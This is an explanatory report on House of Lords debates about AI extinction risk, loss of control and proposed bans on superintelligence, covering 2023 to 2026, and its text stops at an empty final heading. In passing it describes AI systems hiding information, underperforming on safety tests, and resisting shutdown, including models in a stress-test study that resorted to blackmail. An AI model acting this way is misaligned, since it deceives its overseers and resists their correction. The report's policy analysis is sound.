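# Peers on frontier AI and extinction risk in the House of Lords

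## How extinction risk reached the House of Lords, 2023 to 2025

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Since 2023, some of its members, from the main parties and from none, have pressed ministers on the possibility that very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or end human life. Peers took up the subject that summer, within weeks of a one-sentence public warning from AI scientists and company heads. Some of them have since worked with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

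### What a peer can do about AI

Most of a peer's tools are ways of making a minister reply. One is the written question. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces one from 9 May 2023 about the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun to warn about them in public. Viscount Camrose, then a junior technology minister, replied in writing thirteen days later and pointed to the government's white paper on AI. Ministers answer oral questions in the chamber, where other members can follow up for a few minutes. A question for short debate allows longer, time-limited speeches and ends with the minister's reply.

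None of these is binding. The House does not vote at the end or consider text that could become law, and the minister only has to answer. Longer debates on a motion to "take note" of a subject end in a decision, but only that the House has taken note of it. Such debates are meant to let members apply their experience and draw the government's attention to concerns, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023).

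A peer needs a bill to change the law. Any member can introduce a private member's bill, as the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond did on AI regulation, but it must pass both Houses, and it rarely gets through the elected House of Commons without the government's help. A peer can instead try to amend a bill that the government wants. On 6 July 2023 the Bishop of Oxford spoke for a group of AI amendments to the Online Safety Bill, according to *Online Safety Bill* (2023) on the Church of England's parliamentary site, Church in Parliament. Amendments can create binding rules, which a court or regulator can enforce, but only if the Commons accepts them, and they need a government bill on a related subject. Peers who want binding rules on AI developers therefore depend heavily on ministers.

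### Superintelligence, frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match humans across a wide range of tasks, though peers and companies define it differently. Superintelligence would surpass the best humans across all or nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

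The House of Lords Library, which researches subjects for peers before debates, drew on the International AI Safety Report of 2025 to describe two ways people could lose control of AI. They could lose it passively, if decisions became too fast or opaque to follow, or if competition pushed organisations to automate more than they could supervise. Or an AI system could actively undermine control, either because somebody built it to or because of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. In a case of misalignment, a developer specifies a goal imperfectly, the system pursues the goal as specified, and human oversight becomes an obstacle. A capable enough system might then hide information, or underperform on safety tests to conceal what it can do.

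Speakers in the Lords have often conflated losing control of an AI system with human extinction. According to the Library, how bad a loss of control would be depends on the system's objectives and on what it has power over, such as weapons or financial networks. When the Library wrote, at the end of 2025, experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a serious risk.

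### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the sentence that peers have quoted ever since. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

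The Center for AI Safety deliberately left probabilities, dates and policies out of its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In its introduction, the organisation explained that it wanted something succinct that would open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign and to read out in a five-minute speech, but a peer who quoted it still had to find a remedy elsewhere.

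By October 2024 the list of signatories included two people identified as peers, Lord Strathcarron and the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, who sits in the Lords as Lord Rees of Ludlow, is listed only as a professor at Cambridge.

The first exchange in the chamber came on 26 June, four weeks after publication. Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former Bishop of Oxford who sits as a crossbencher (a member without a party), asked what ministers were doing towards a global agreement on advanced AI, and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour home secretary, made the starkest case. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, he argued that AI would within a very short period be more intelligent than people but would lack empathy. He said that "anybody or anything without empathy is,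 by definition, psychopathic", and that AI would therefore achieve its ends by any means.

This argument moves too quickly. Many machines lack empathy and harm nobody, so the danger has to come from goals that conflict with ours and the power to pursue them. The Library's account of misalignment tries to supply this missing step. Camrose nonetheless conceded that the risk was there, though opinions varied on whether and when AI would overtake human intelligence, and that without collective action "the scenario that the noble Lord paints will become reality". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had already asked whether a U-turn was coming, since the Prime Minister was calling unregulated AI an existential threat while the white paper offered a voluntary scheme run sector by sector. Camrose defended the white paper as agile.

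The white paper, published that March, had set out what can be called point-of-use regulation, in which existing regulators oversee how AI is used in their own fields and no general law governs how companies develop it.

### The debate of 24 July 2023

A month later the House held a full debate on a motion to take note of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer and working engineer, opened the debate, and 28 members spoke, including the minister. Most of them talked about subjects other than extinction, such as hospitals, copyright, journalism, weapons and jobs.

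Ravensdale raised the extreme case early in his speech. According to Hansard (2023), he described superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area" and compared its arrival to the morning in 1519 when the Aztecs saw Cortés's sails. He also applied to AI the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change, that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify heavy spending now, even if the most likely outcome is mild. That argument needs at least a rough estimate of the chance, which Ravensdale did not give, and some reason to think the spending would reduce it. His proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted a public research body for AI, because he thought government cannot regulate what it does not understand, and he wanted the white paper's five principles put into law.

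Only Fairfax gave his whole speech to existential risk. "Five minutes is not long to discuss the possible extinction of humanity", he said, and he spent most of them citing experts. He cited Hinton and Bengio as predicting that AI able to disempower humanity might become possible within five to 20 years. He said that two decades of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had produced no significant progress and no consensus. He then read out the extinction statement and described its signatories as "shouting 'Fire!'". He asked whether his listeners would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing, and closed by quoting Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night".

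Fairfax's aeroplane comparison shows why a small probability can be intolerable, but his argument depends on the 5% figure, for which he gave no source. He also dismissed the doubters too quickly, accusing them of protecting their commercial interests. That may have been true of some people in the industry, but it did not apply to a sociologist or an astrophysicist in the same chamber, and one could as easily ask what the company heads who had signed the statement stood to gain from it. In 2023 Fairfax asked for risk assessments, outside audits, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave before release, and the reporting of incidents, but not for a ban.

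Several other peers took the risk seriously in passing. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, called AI "a potentially existential risk" like climate change. Viscount Chandos, also Labour, thought the danger should not be lightly dismissed as scaremongering. The crossbencher Lord Bilimoria found it frightening. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, once Labour's deputy leader, went further, declaring that a "singularity", the point at which technological advance becomes uncontrollable, was now inevitable. He said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be safer if all held back. He took some comfort from the example of nuclear weapons, where rivals had found that they shared an interest in avoiding catastrophe.

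On the other side, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present opportunities and risks. She thought it convenient for technology companies that so few people understood what was going on. Baroness Primarolo, for Labour, said that the hype left out people whose lives AI was already changing, such as warehouse workers in Coventry who earned £10.50 an hour and could never know their targets. Lord Giddens, the sociologist, did not wholly accept Hinton's warning, arguing that science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace. His argument is a reason to doubt that AI could take over the work of science, but it has less force against loss of control, since people could lose control of a system that had not replaced those institutions.

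Rees, who had signed the statement, allowed that the headlines about human extinction "may be scaremongering". He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about our coming to depend on interconnected networks whose failure could bring down the electricity grid or the internet. Yet he also called the misuse or malfunction of AI a potential threat on the scale of a pandemic. A signature is weak evidence of what the signatory fears, because someone can agree that extinction risk deserves priority and still think a network failure is the more likely disaster.

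Lord St John of Bletso, another crossbencher, had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers put the chance of extinction through loss of control at 10% or more. He believed there was no existential threat while work concentrated on narrow AI, built for particular tasks, and general AI remained theoretical. Leading companies, however, were openly trying to build general AI. He also thought an agreed moratorium on development was impossible. The economic historian Lord Skidelsky came close to agreeing. He described that spring's open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which sought a six-month pause, and judged its detailed proposals sensible but very difficult. He argued that no state pauses in the middle of a military race and that "the race itself has to stop".

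In reply, Camrose listed superintelligence endangering humanity among the risks that are hard to quantify. He said ministers would need to consider such risks carefully and, "where appropriate", address them. He told Fairfax that new central government functions would monitor AI risks, including existential ones. He pointed to £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and to a global summit on AI safety that autumn. On legislation, he said only that the white paper was a first step and that the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed". He did not commit to imposing any duty on companies that might create the risk.

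Ravensdale closed the debate by quoting his eight-year-old son: "We should stop inventing it, Daddy." He hoped for an AI bill in the autumn. The House agreed to the motion to take note.

### From warnings to a promise of law

In November 2023 the government held its summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests frontier models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The government did not introduce an AI bill. On 2 February 2024, after taking evidence, Stowell's Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises the findings. Members thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should attend more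 to opportunities and near-term harms. They considered fears for human existence exaggerated, but they did not rule out catastrophe, and they recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

Fairfax made a new argument from the extinction statement seven weeks later, on 22 March, when the House debated Holmes's bill. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), he declared that he was a long-term investor in at least one fund with AI holdings. In 2023 he had cited company leaders' signatures on the statement as proof of danger. He now argued that because these leaders were still racing one another towards AGI, believing in the danger did not slow anybody down. This argument is stronger than his earlier one because it holds even if the signatories are wrong about extinction, since competing firms will not reliably restrain themselves.

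He wanted a dedicated, well-funded AI regulator, and he insisted that the AI Safety Institute was not one. He also quoted with approval a joint statement by Chinese and western scientists in Beijing, who wanted governments to register AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. He reported a "strong suspicion" that the Prime Minister had succumbed to regulatory capture, meaning that the industry had won over the people meant to oversee it, but he offered little evidence for this.

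The Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, as recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell, who had complained of doom-saying sixteen months before, asked for early warning indicators of catastrophic risk. Lord Kamall, a Conservative on the committee, recalled that witnesses had thought catastrophe unlikely in the next few years but not impossible. Lord Knight of Weymouth, for Labour, accepted that AI could pose a risk of extinction and that it needed a regulatory response, but doubted that the danger was imminent.

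By then Labour had won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. Unlike point-of-use regulation, this would place the duties on developers. The King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, covered the same developers but committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Five days later Fairfax told the House that this was more than the last government had been willing to do, "but it is still not an AI Bill" (Hansard, 2024).

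The House of Lords Library traced the government's subsequent plans for an AI bill. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said that the government was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". In June the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped the idea of a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next parliamentary session. On 3 December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". By the end of 2025 the government had published neither a draft bill nor the consultation.

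## ControlAI's campaign and the peers who joined it

While ministers delayed their AI bill, ControlAI was asking parliamentarians individually to demand one. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the organisation, and its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The first statement ControlAI asked British politicians to sign was much milder than the ban it seeks.

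### From a first email to a signature

ControlAI says it began briefing UK lawmakers in November 2024. The most detailed account of how it recruits them is a post by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited money. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The post discloses all this and is best read as a friendly account.

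ControlAI began the campaign with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff wrote to politicians they did not know, offered a briefing on extinction risk, and asked for a signature. They then encouraged signatories to speak in public and act in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed. About 48.5% of those who came to a meeting without already supporting the cause went on to sign. At that rate 160 meetings would bring in fewer than 80 signatures, so a large minority of signatories must have joined another way, for instance by replying to an email. ControlAI's UK subscribers also sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

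They signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is three short paragraphs long. It first refers to the 2023 extinction statement. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour backbencher could sign without going beyond the party's programme, and a Conservative could sign to hold Labour to it.

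### The peers who signed

On 8 December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the call, and TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) repeated the figure the next day. All of ControlAI's totals, including this one, count members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Of the 125 who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

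ControlAI's published list that month named 44 members of the Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Hereford. Conservatives were the largest party group and included Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister; Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a former environment minister; Baroness Evans of Bowes Park, a former Leader of the House of Lords; and Lord Fairfax. The Labour names included Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who has been a health minister and an energy minister, and Baroness Berger, a former MP. Two Liberal Democrats signed, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord McNally, a former justice minister. The crossbenchers included Baroness Kidron, a film director who campaigns for children's safety online, Lord Ravensdale, and Lord Butler of Brockwell, who once ran the civil service. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern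 Ireland, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick also signed, and both had led parties there.

Camrose's name is the most surprising, since he had defended the voluntary scheme in 2023. City AM reported that by the end of 2025 he wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, so that developers would have to test them and fit off switches. He may have changed his position partly because he was freer to speak in opposition, but he also knew the voluntary approach from working on it in government. Lord Rees, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, was not on ControlAI's list.

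### How the count compares with other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other well-known and fairly successful British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. For each campaign, they recorded the number of supporters, the time taken and the staff employed, and graded how demanding and how novel its request was. They concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it, and had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The table gives their figures for ControlAI and four of the others.

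| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 (93 at Westminster) | 16 months | Signed a public statement |
| Zero Hour | 246 at Westminster | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law |
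| Results UK | More than 375 | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |

How ControlAI's recruitment rate ranks against other campaigns depends on which politicians are counted. Its Westminster supporters were split almost equally between MPs and peers, so about 46 were MPs, or some 35 a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year and the Big Ask well over 100 a year. ControlAI looks fast because it also approached peers and devolved politicians, who make up nearly two thirds of its total. If MPs and peers are both counted, it still recruited faster than Zero Hour, with about 70 a year against 45.

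The post reasonably answers that a wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and most of the public already wanted a referendum, whereas ControlAI started with a subject that few politicians had heard of. The post is less convincing when it rates ControlAI's request as highly demanding. Its own example of a demanding request is asking a politician to publicly back specific legislation, and ControlAI's statement does not name any.

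A count of signatures also doesn't measure how far a signatory would go, such as whether they would vote against the party whip. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act 2008, and the post concedes that the People's Pledge contributed to a constitutional change far bigger than anything ControlAI has achieved. Support can also fall sharply at an election, as it did in 2024 for the Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, which went from more than 130 MPs to 49. ControlAI is less exposed to such losses because its supporters come from several parties and about half of those at Westminster are unelected peers.

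### Help with debates and amendments

ControlAI also advises its supporters on debates, amendments and legislation. Hunt acknowledged this on 29 January 2026, when he opened a question for short debate on an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records, and at the end of his speech counted it among the members of an emerging coalition. Three weeks earlier, Fairfax had asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international ban. These requests match ControlAI's programme almost point for point and go well beyond the audits and tests he wanted in 2023.

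On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a Commons amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs supported the amendment but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly. Sobel later urged the Lords to take it up.

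An organisation that briefs a politician, helps with the speech and then drafts the bill has considerable influence over what Parliament hears, and someone who has heard only one side may not know the best objections. Hunt at least declared the help in the chamber. The industry has far greater access to government than ControlAI does. In official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. As they admit, this compares access to ministers with briefings of backbenchers, so it is a poor guide to who persuades Parliament. ControlAI's limited access to ministers may explain why it put its effort into people who can make ministers answer questions.

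### What the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would do

In December 2025 Sobel was still asking for regulation. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he proposed the AI Security Institute as the regulator and argued that a bill aimed only at the most powerful systems would let specialised AI thrive. On 8 September 2026 he asked for a ban instead, introducing a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. ControlAI had drafted and published the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

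Clause 3 of the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it is able to neutralise, subvert, get round or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human abilities, so a court would not have to measure intelligence. However, it would exclude a system that outdid every living scientist but posed no such threat, and it might include a much narrower one that could cripple the intelligence services.

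It would also be hard to prove that a system had this ability before the system used it. Much of the draft therefore deals with what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or achieve on the way to superintelligence. The first is computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who was using it, how much and for what, and report any suspicion of a crime. The other precursors are four skills that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills, for example by filtering the data they train their models on.

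The last precursor is automated AI research, which the draft would make it a crime to pursue intentionally. The term covers research in which AI systems shape the aims or methods without a person approving these before each important stage. City AM reported that Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, expected that humanity might have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves, a decision the draft would make in advance for the UK.

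Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence, or helped to, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed. The Home Secretary would run the scheme and could send in inspectors, suspend work, and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a developer that had broken no rules.

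These offences cover more than the title suggests. Under clause 7, deliberately producing a material improvement in any of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and it is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. A firm that trained an AI system to break into clients' networks autonomously, so that the clients could fix the vulnerabilities, would be improving one of the restricted skills. Its directors could in principle face a life sentence for building the kind of specialised tool that ControlAI praises in its statement. The draft also has some inconsistencies. Clause 20, for instance, sets a fine for breaching clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

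The draft would have little direct force abroad, because work done wholly outside the UK would not be an offence. It would affect Google DeepMind in London much more than laboratories in California or China. For the rest of the world, it relies on clause 32, which would require the Home Secretary to seek a global treaty banning superintelligence. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but said it would force the government to face the threat.

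The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

### Who has asked for a ban

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, asking him to back the bill and to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement with "a coalition of the willing". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 former ministers had signed, and named Butler, Goldsmith, Foster and the Labour MP John McDonnell among the signatories. All four were already on ControlAI's list in May. Baroness Benjamin, the Liberal Democrat peer and broadcaster, also signed but had not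 been on that list.

The two groups overlap but are not the same. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so a dozen or more of them evidently did not sign the letter, though not signing proves little about any one person. Campaigners cannot count all 125 signatures on the statement as support for a ban, because the statement asked only for binding regulation, which could mean compulsory testing and an off switch, as Camrose proposed. Even Berger, who was leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), defined success that July as serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of the threat, and "guardrails".

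Browne, by contrast, has argued for a ban under his own name. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, published his commentary *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in 2026, as he was retiring from the Lords. He recalled that before the first nuclear test some scientists feared the explosion would set the atmosphere alight, and went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He argued that today's AI scientists have made no such reassuring calculation and have no method in sight for controlling a system more intelligent than people. In his view, the AI Security Institute cannot protect the country because its tests are voluntary. He wanted the UK to ban superintelligence at home, then persuade other states to support a global ban.

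Browne thought that every government should be able to agree to this, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government that believed its own laboratories could control the technology would still have a reason to develop it. In 2025 Browne had also joined Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 others in signing an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public consented. ControlAI's draft bill is stricter, because it has no provision for lifting its ban.

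Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. It had very little chance of being debated, since MPs usually spend most of such a Friday on the first few bills. UK Parliament did not include it among the 28 bills listed for 4 December.

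## The January 2026 debates on banning superintelligence

Peers debated a ban on superintelligence in two questions for short debate, on 8 and 29 January 2026. This was eight months before Sobel put a ban to the Commons. Twelve members spoke before the minister in the first debate and ten in the second. Only Foster and Clement-Jones spoke in both.

### Fairfax's three requests

Fairfax cited Sir Ken McCallum, the director-general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who in October 2025 had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. McCallum was more guarded than Fairfax. According to the House of Lords Library, he said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, called himself on the whole a tech optimist, and denied that he was forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's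 potential to cause harm, which is a good reason for MI5 to study the problem but falls well short of endorsing a ban. Fairfax told peers that a superintelligent system would not let people switch it off, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* as an illustration.

According to Hansard (2026), he asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years to do this. He said companies were racing to build superintelligence, possibly by 2030, and were developing machines that could improve themselves. He added that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A minister could grant the first request but refuse the second, believing that a British ban would be useless while American and Chinese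 laboratories carried on.

Goldsmith was the only other speaker that day to call outright for a prohibition, "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". He said many parliamentarians had already done the same. If he meant ControlAI's supporters, he overstated what they had signed. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher and paediatrician, agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said but feared that five years was optimistic. Most of the other speakers wanted legislation of some kind.

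Kidron, who is also on ControlAI's list, argued that AI will escape control because people have designed systems for which nobody is responsible and in which nobody can intervene in time, not because it suddenly becomes clever. She worried about Britain's dependence on foreign technology that the state can neither inspect nor stop using, and gave the example of a £240 million defence contract with Palantir, an American software company. Her concern is close to the passive loss of control that the Library had described. A ban on superintelligence would not address it, because the systems she had in mind are already in use.

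Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green Party peer, doubted the claims about AGI. She said a growing number of experts thought that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence without something like a physical body. She was more concerned about what would happen to a society that relies on AI when the electricity fails, as it just had for 45,000 households in Berlin. If Bennett is right about language models, a ban would forbid something that companies cannot build with their current methods. That is more a reason to spend political effort on other problems than to oppose the ban.

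### Hunt's case for a moratorium

On 29 January, Hunt argued that AI companies have made superintelligence their explicit goal and that each feels compelled to move faster because its competitors are doing so, yet none can guarantee that it would control the result (Hansard, 2026). He quoted the AI Security Institute's warning from the previous month that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He argued that military powers have an obvious motive to seek an advantage, but that a state would gain nothing if it lost control of AI in its weapons or power grid. He concluded that a treaty should be possible because every government has the same reason to want one.

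Hunt asked for less than the title of his debate suggested. He said he was no Luddite, and urged ministers to put safeguards around the development of superintelligence, so that it stays "safe and controllable", and to work towards a common position with other countries. Both he and Foster cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt wanted to take Hassabis at his word. The remark fits Hunt's account of the race, but it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything until everyone else has agreed.

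Like Browne's argument, Hunt's fails if a government expects to keep control. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger supported Hunt, but the first danger he listed was that a small group of people might control a superintelligence and use it to concentrate economic and political power. If that can happen, somebody stands to gain, and the shared interest that Hunt's argument relies on disappears. Clement-Jones supplied a stronger premise when he said that no method exists to control AI systems smarter than people. But a treaty also requires the governments in the race to believe this.

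The ten speakers were almost evenly divided. Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope". Foster wanted a moratorium with verifiable commitments from all the major AI-developing nations. The Bishop of Hereford drew on Thomas Aquinas to distinguish intelligence from wisdom and love. The bishop thought a moratorium was the only safe course until people could build such virtues into machines, along with the means to shut them down safely. Engineers can test whether a machine shuts down on command, but it is hard to imagine how they would test it for love. The bishop also said that early examples of "super AI" had resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. The study that the Library describes stress-tested existing models, not a superintelligence, in an imaginary company.

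Clement-Jones said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he described as including a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support. He seems to have merged two documents. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. The conditions about consensus and public support come from a separate statement, which Browne signed and Foster cited, and which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Although Clement-Jones did not explicitly ask for a moratorium, his description leaves little doubt that he favours a ban.

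Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but not achievable for now. The other four, Lord Tarassenko, Lord Patel, Lord Markham and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, opposed one or expected it to fail.

### Whether a moratorium could be enforced

Markham, who spoke for the Conservative opposition, made the fullest case against a ban. He said that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and the resources of a state, and that other countries can see the work, yet North Korea still acquired them. He thought superintelligence would require far less and be much easier to hide, so a rogue state or even al-Qaeda might develop it undetected.

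Goldsmith had described the industry very differently three weeks earlier. The most advanced AI systems depend on state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers can make only with scarce lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Companies then install the chips in massive data centres. Goldsmith saw these as points where governments could monitor and control development, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

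Goldsmith's argument is stronger for frontier AI as companies build it now. Al-Qaeda cannot make advanced chips, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is difficult to conceal. But Markham's worry becomes more serious with time. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, and a finished model is a file, which a spy could steal instead of building a data centre to train one. Controls on chips might therefore sustain a moratorium for some years but probably not for ever. That would be long enough for those who, like Goldsmith, want a halt until somebody learns how to control superintelligence, provided that somebody learns in that time.

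Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. He concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable, but did not explain why in his four minutes of speaking time. Strasburger conceded that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but said there was no choice. Even if a treaty is necessary, it may not be workable, and governments that broke it could get ahead in AI development while others complied.

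Markham also feared that a "one-sided moratorium" would restrict the West while North Korea and al-Qaeda carried on. But Hunt had asked for an international moratorium. Markham's objection applies better to Fairfax, who wanted the UK to prevent development on its own soil without waiting for other countries. A British ban would harm Britain's own AI industry, but it would be unlikely to give North Korea the lead, because American laboratories could continue.

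Markham also expected whoever built superintelligence first to take everything. That is true only if the winner can control it, and Markham himself accepted the danger of AI pursuing objectives different from ours. He wanted almost unlimited resources for checking that models are aligned and for investigating kill switches, which he would share with the world. Without a working kill switch, the winner may gain nothing by being first. He could still reply that a western laboratory is more likely than a North Korean one to look for such a switch before going ahead.

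Patel, a crossbencher and doctor, first said he agreed with Hunt about moratoriums, then said they would not work. He preferred regulation in co-operation with countries that had already begun, such as South Korea and Australia, because he did not want to lose the medical benefits of AI, such as protein folding. Tarassenko had just explained why this is a poor example. He had described a Google DeepMind scale that rates narrow and general AI separately, from level 1, roughly an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which solved protein folding, is already at level 5, but only for that task. A moratorium on general superintelligence would not affect it, as long as the treaty's drafters distinguished narrow from general AI.

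Stevenson, a Labour peer, wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, arguing that inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in human beings. Hunt had already given an example of a limit on inquiry that did little harm to science. He took it from Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, who had raised it on 8 January and again in the chamber that week. In the early 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. The rule has lasted 40 years, and Hunt and Harding credit the settlement with helping British embryology.

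Warnock's committee shows that a country can set a limit before the technology reaches it. But her limit was unusually easy to define because it was a number of days, 14, whereas Camrose complained on 8 January that governments, companies and researchers had not even agreed on what AGI means. Warnock's rule could also work in Britain without rival powers adopting it. Harding herself asked for a similar inquiry into AI, not a ban, and Tarassenko supported her.

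### The treaties peers cited

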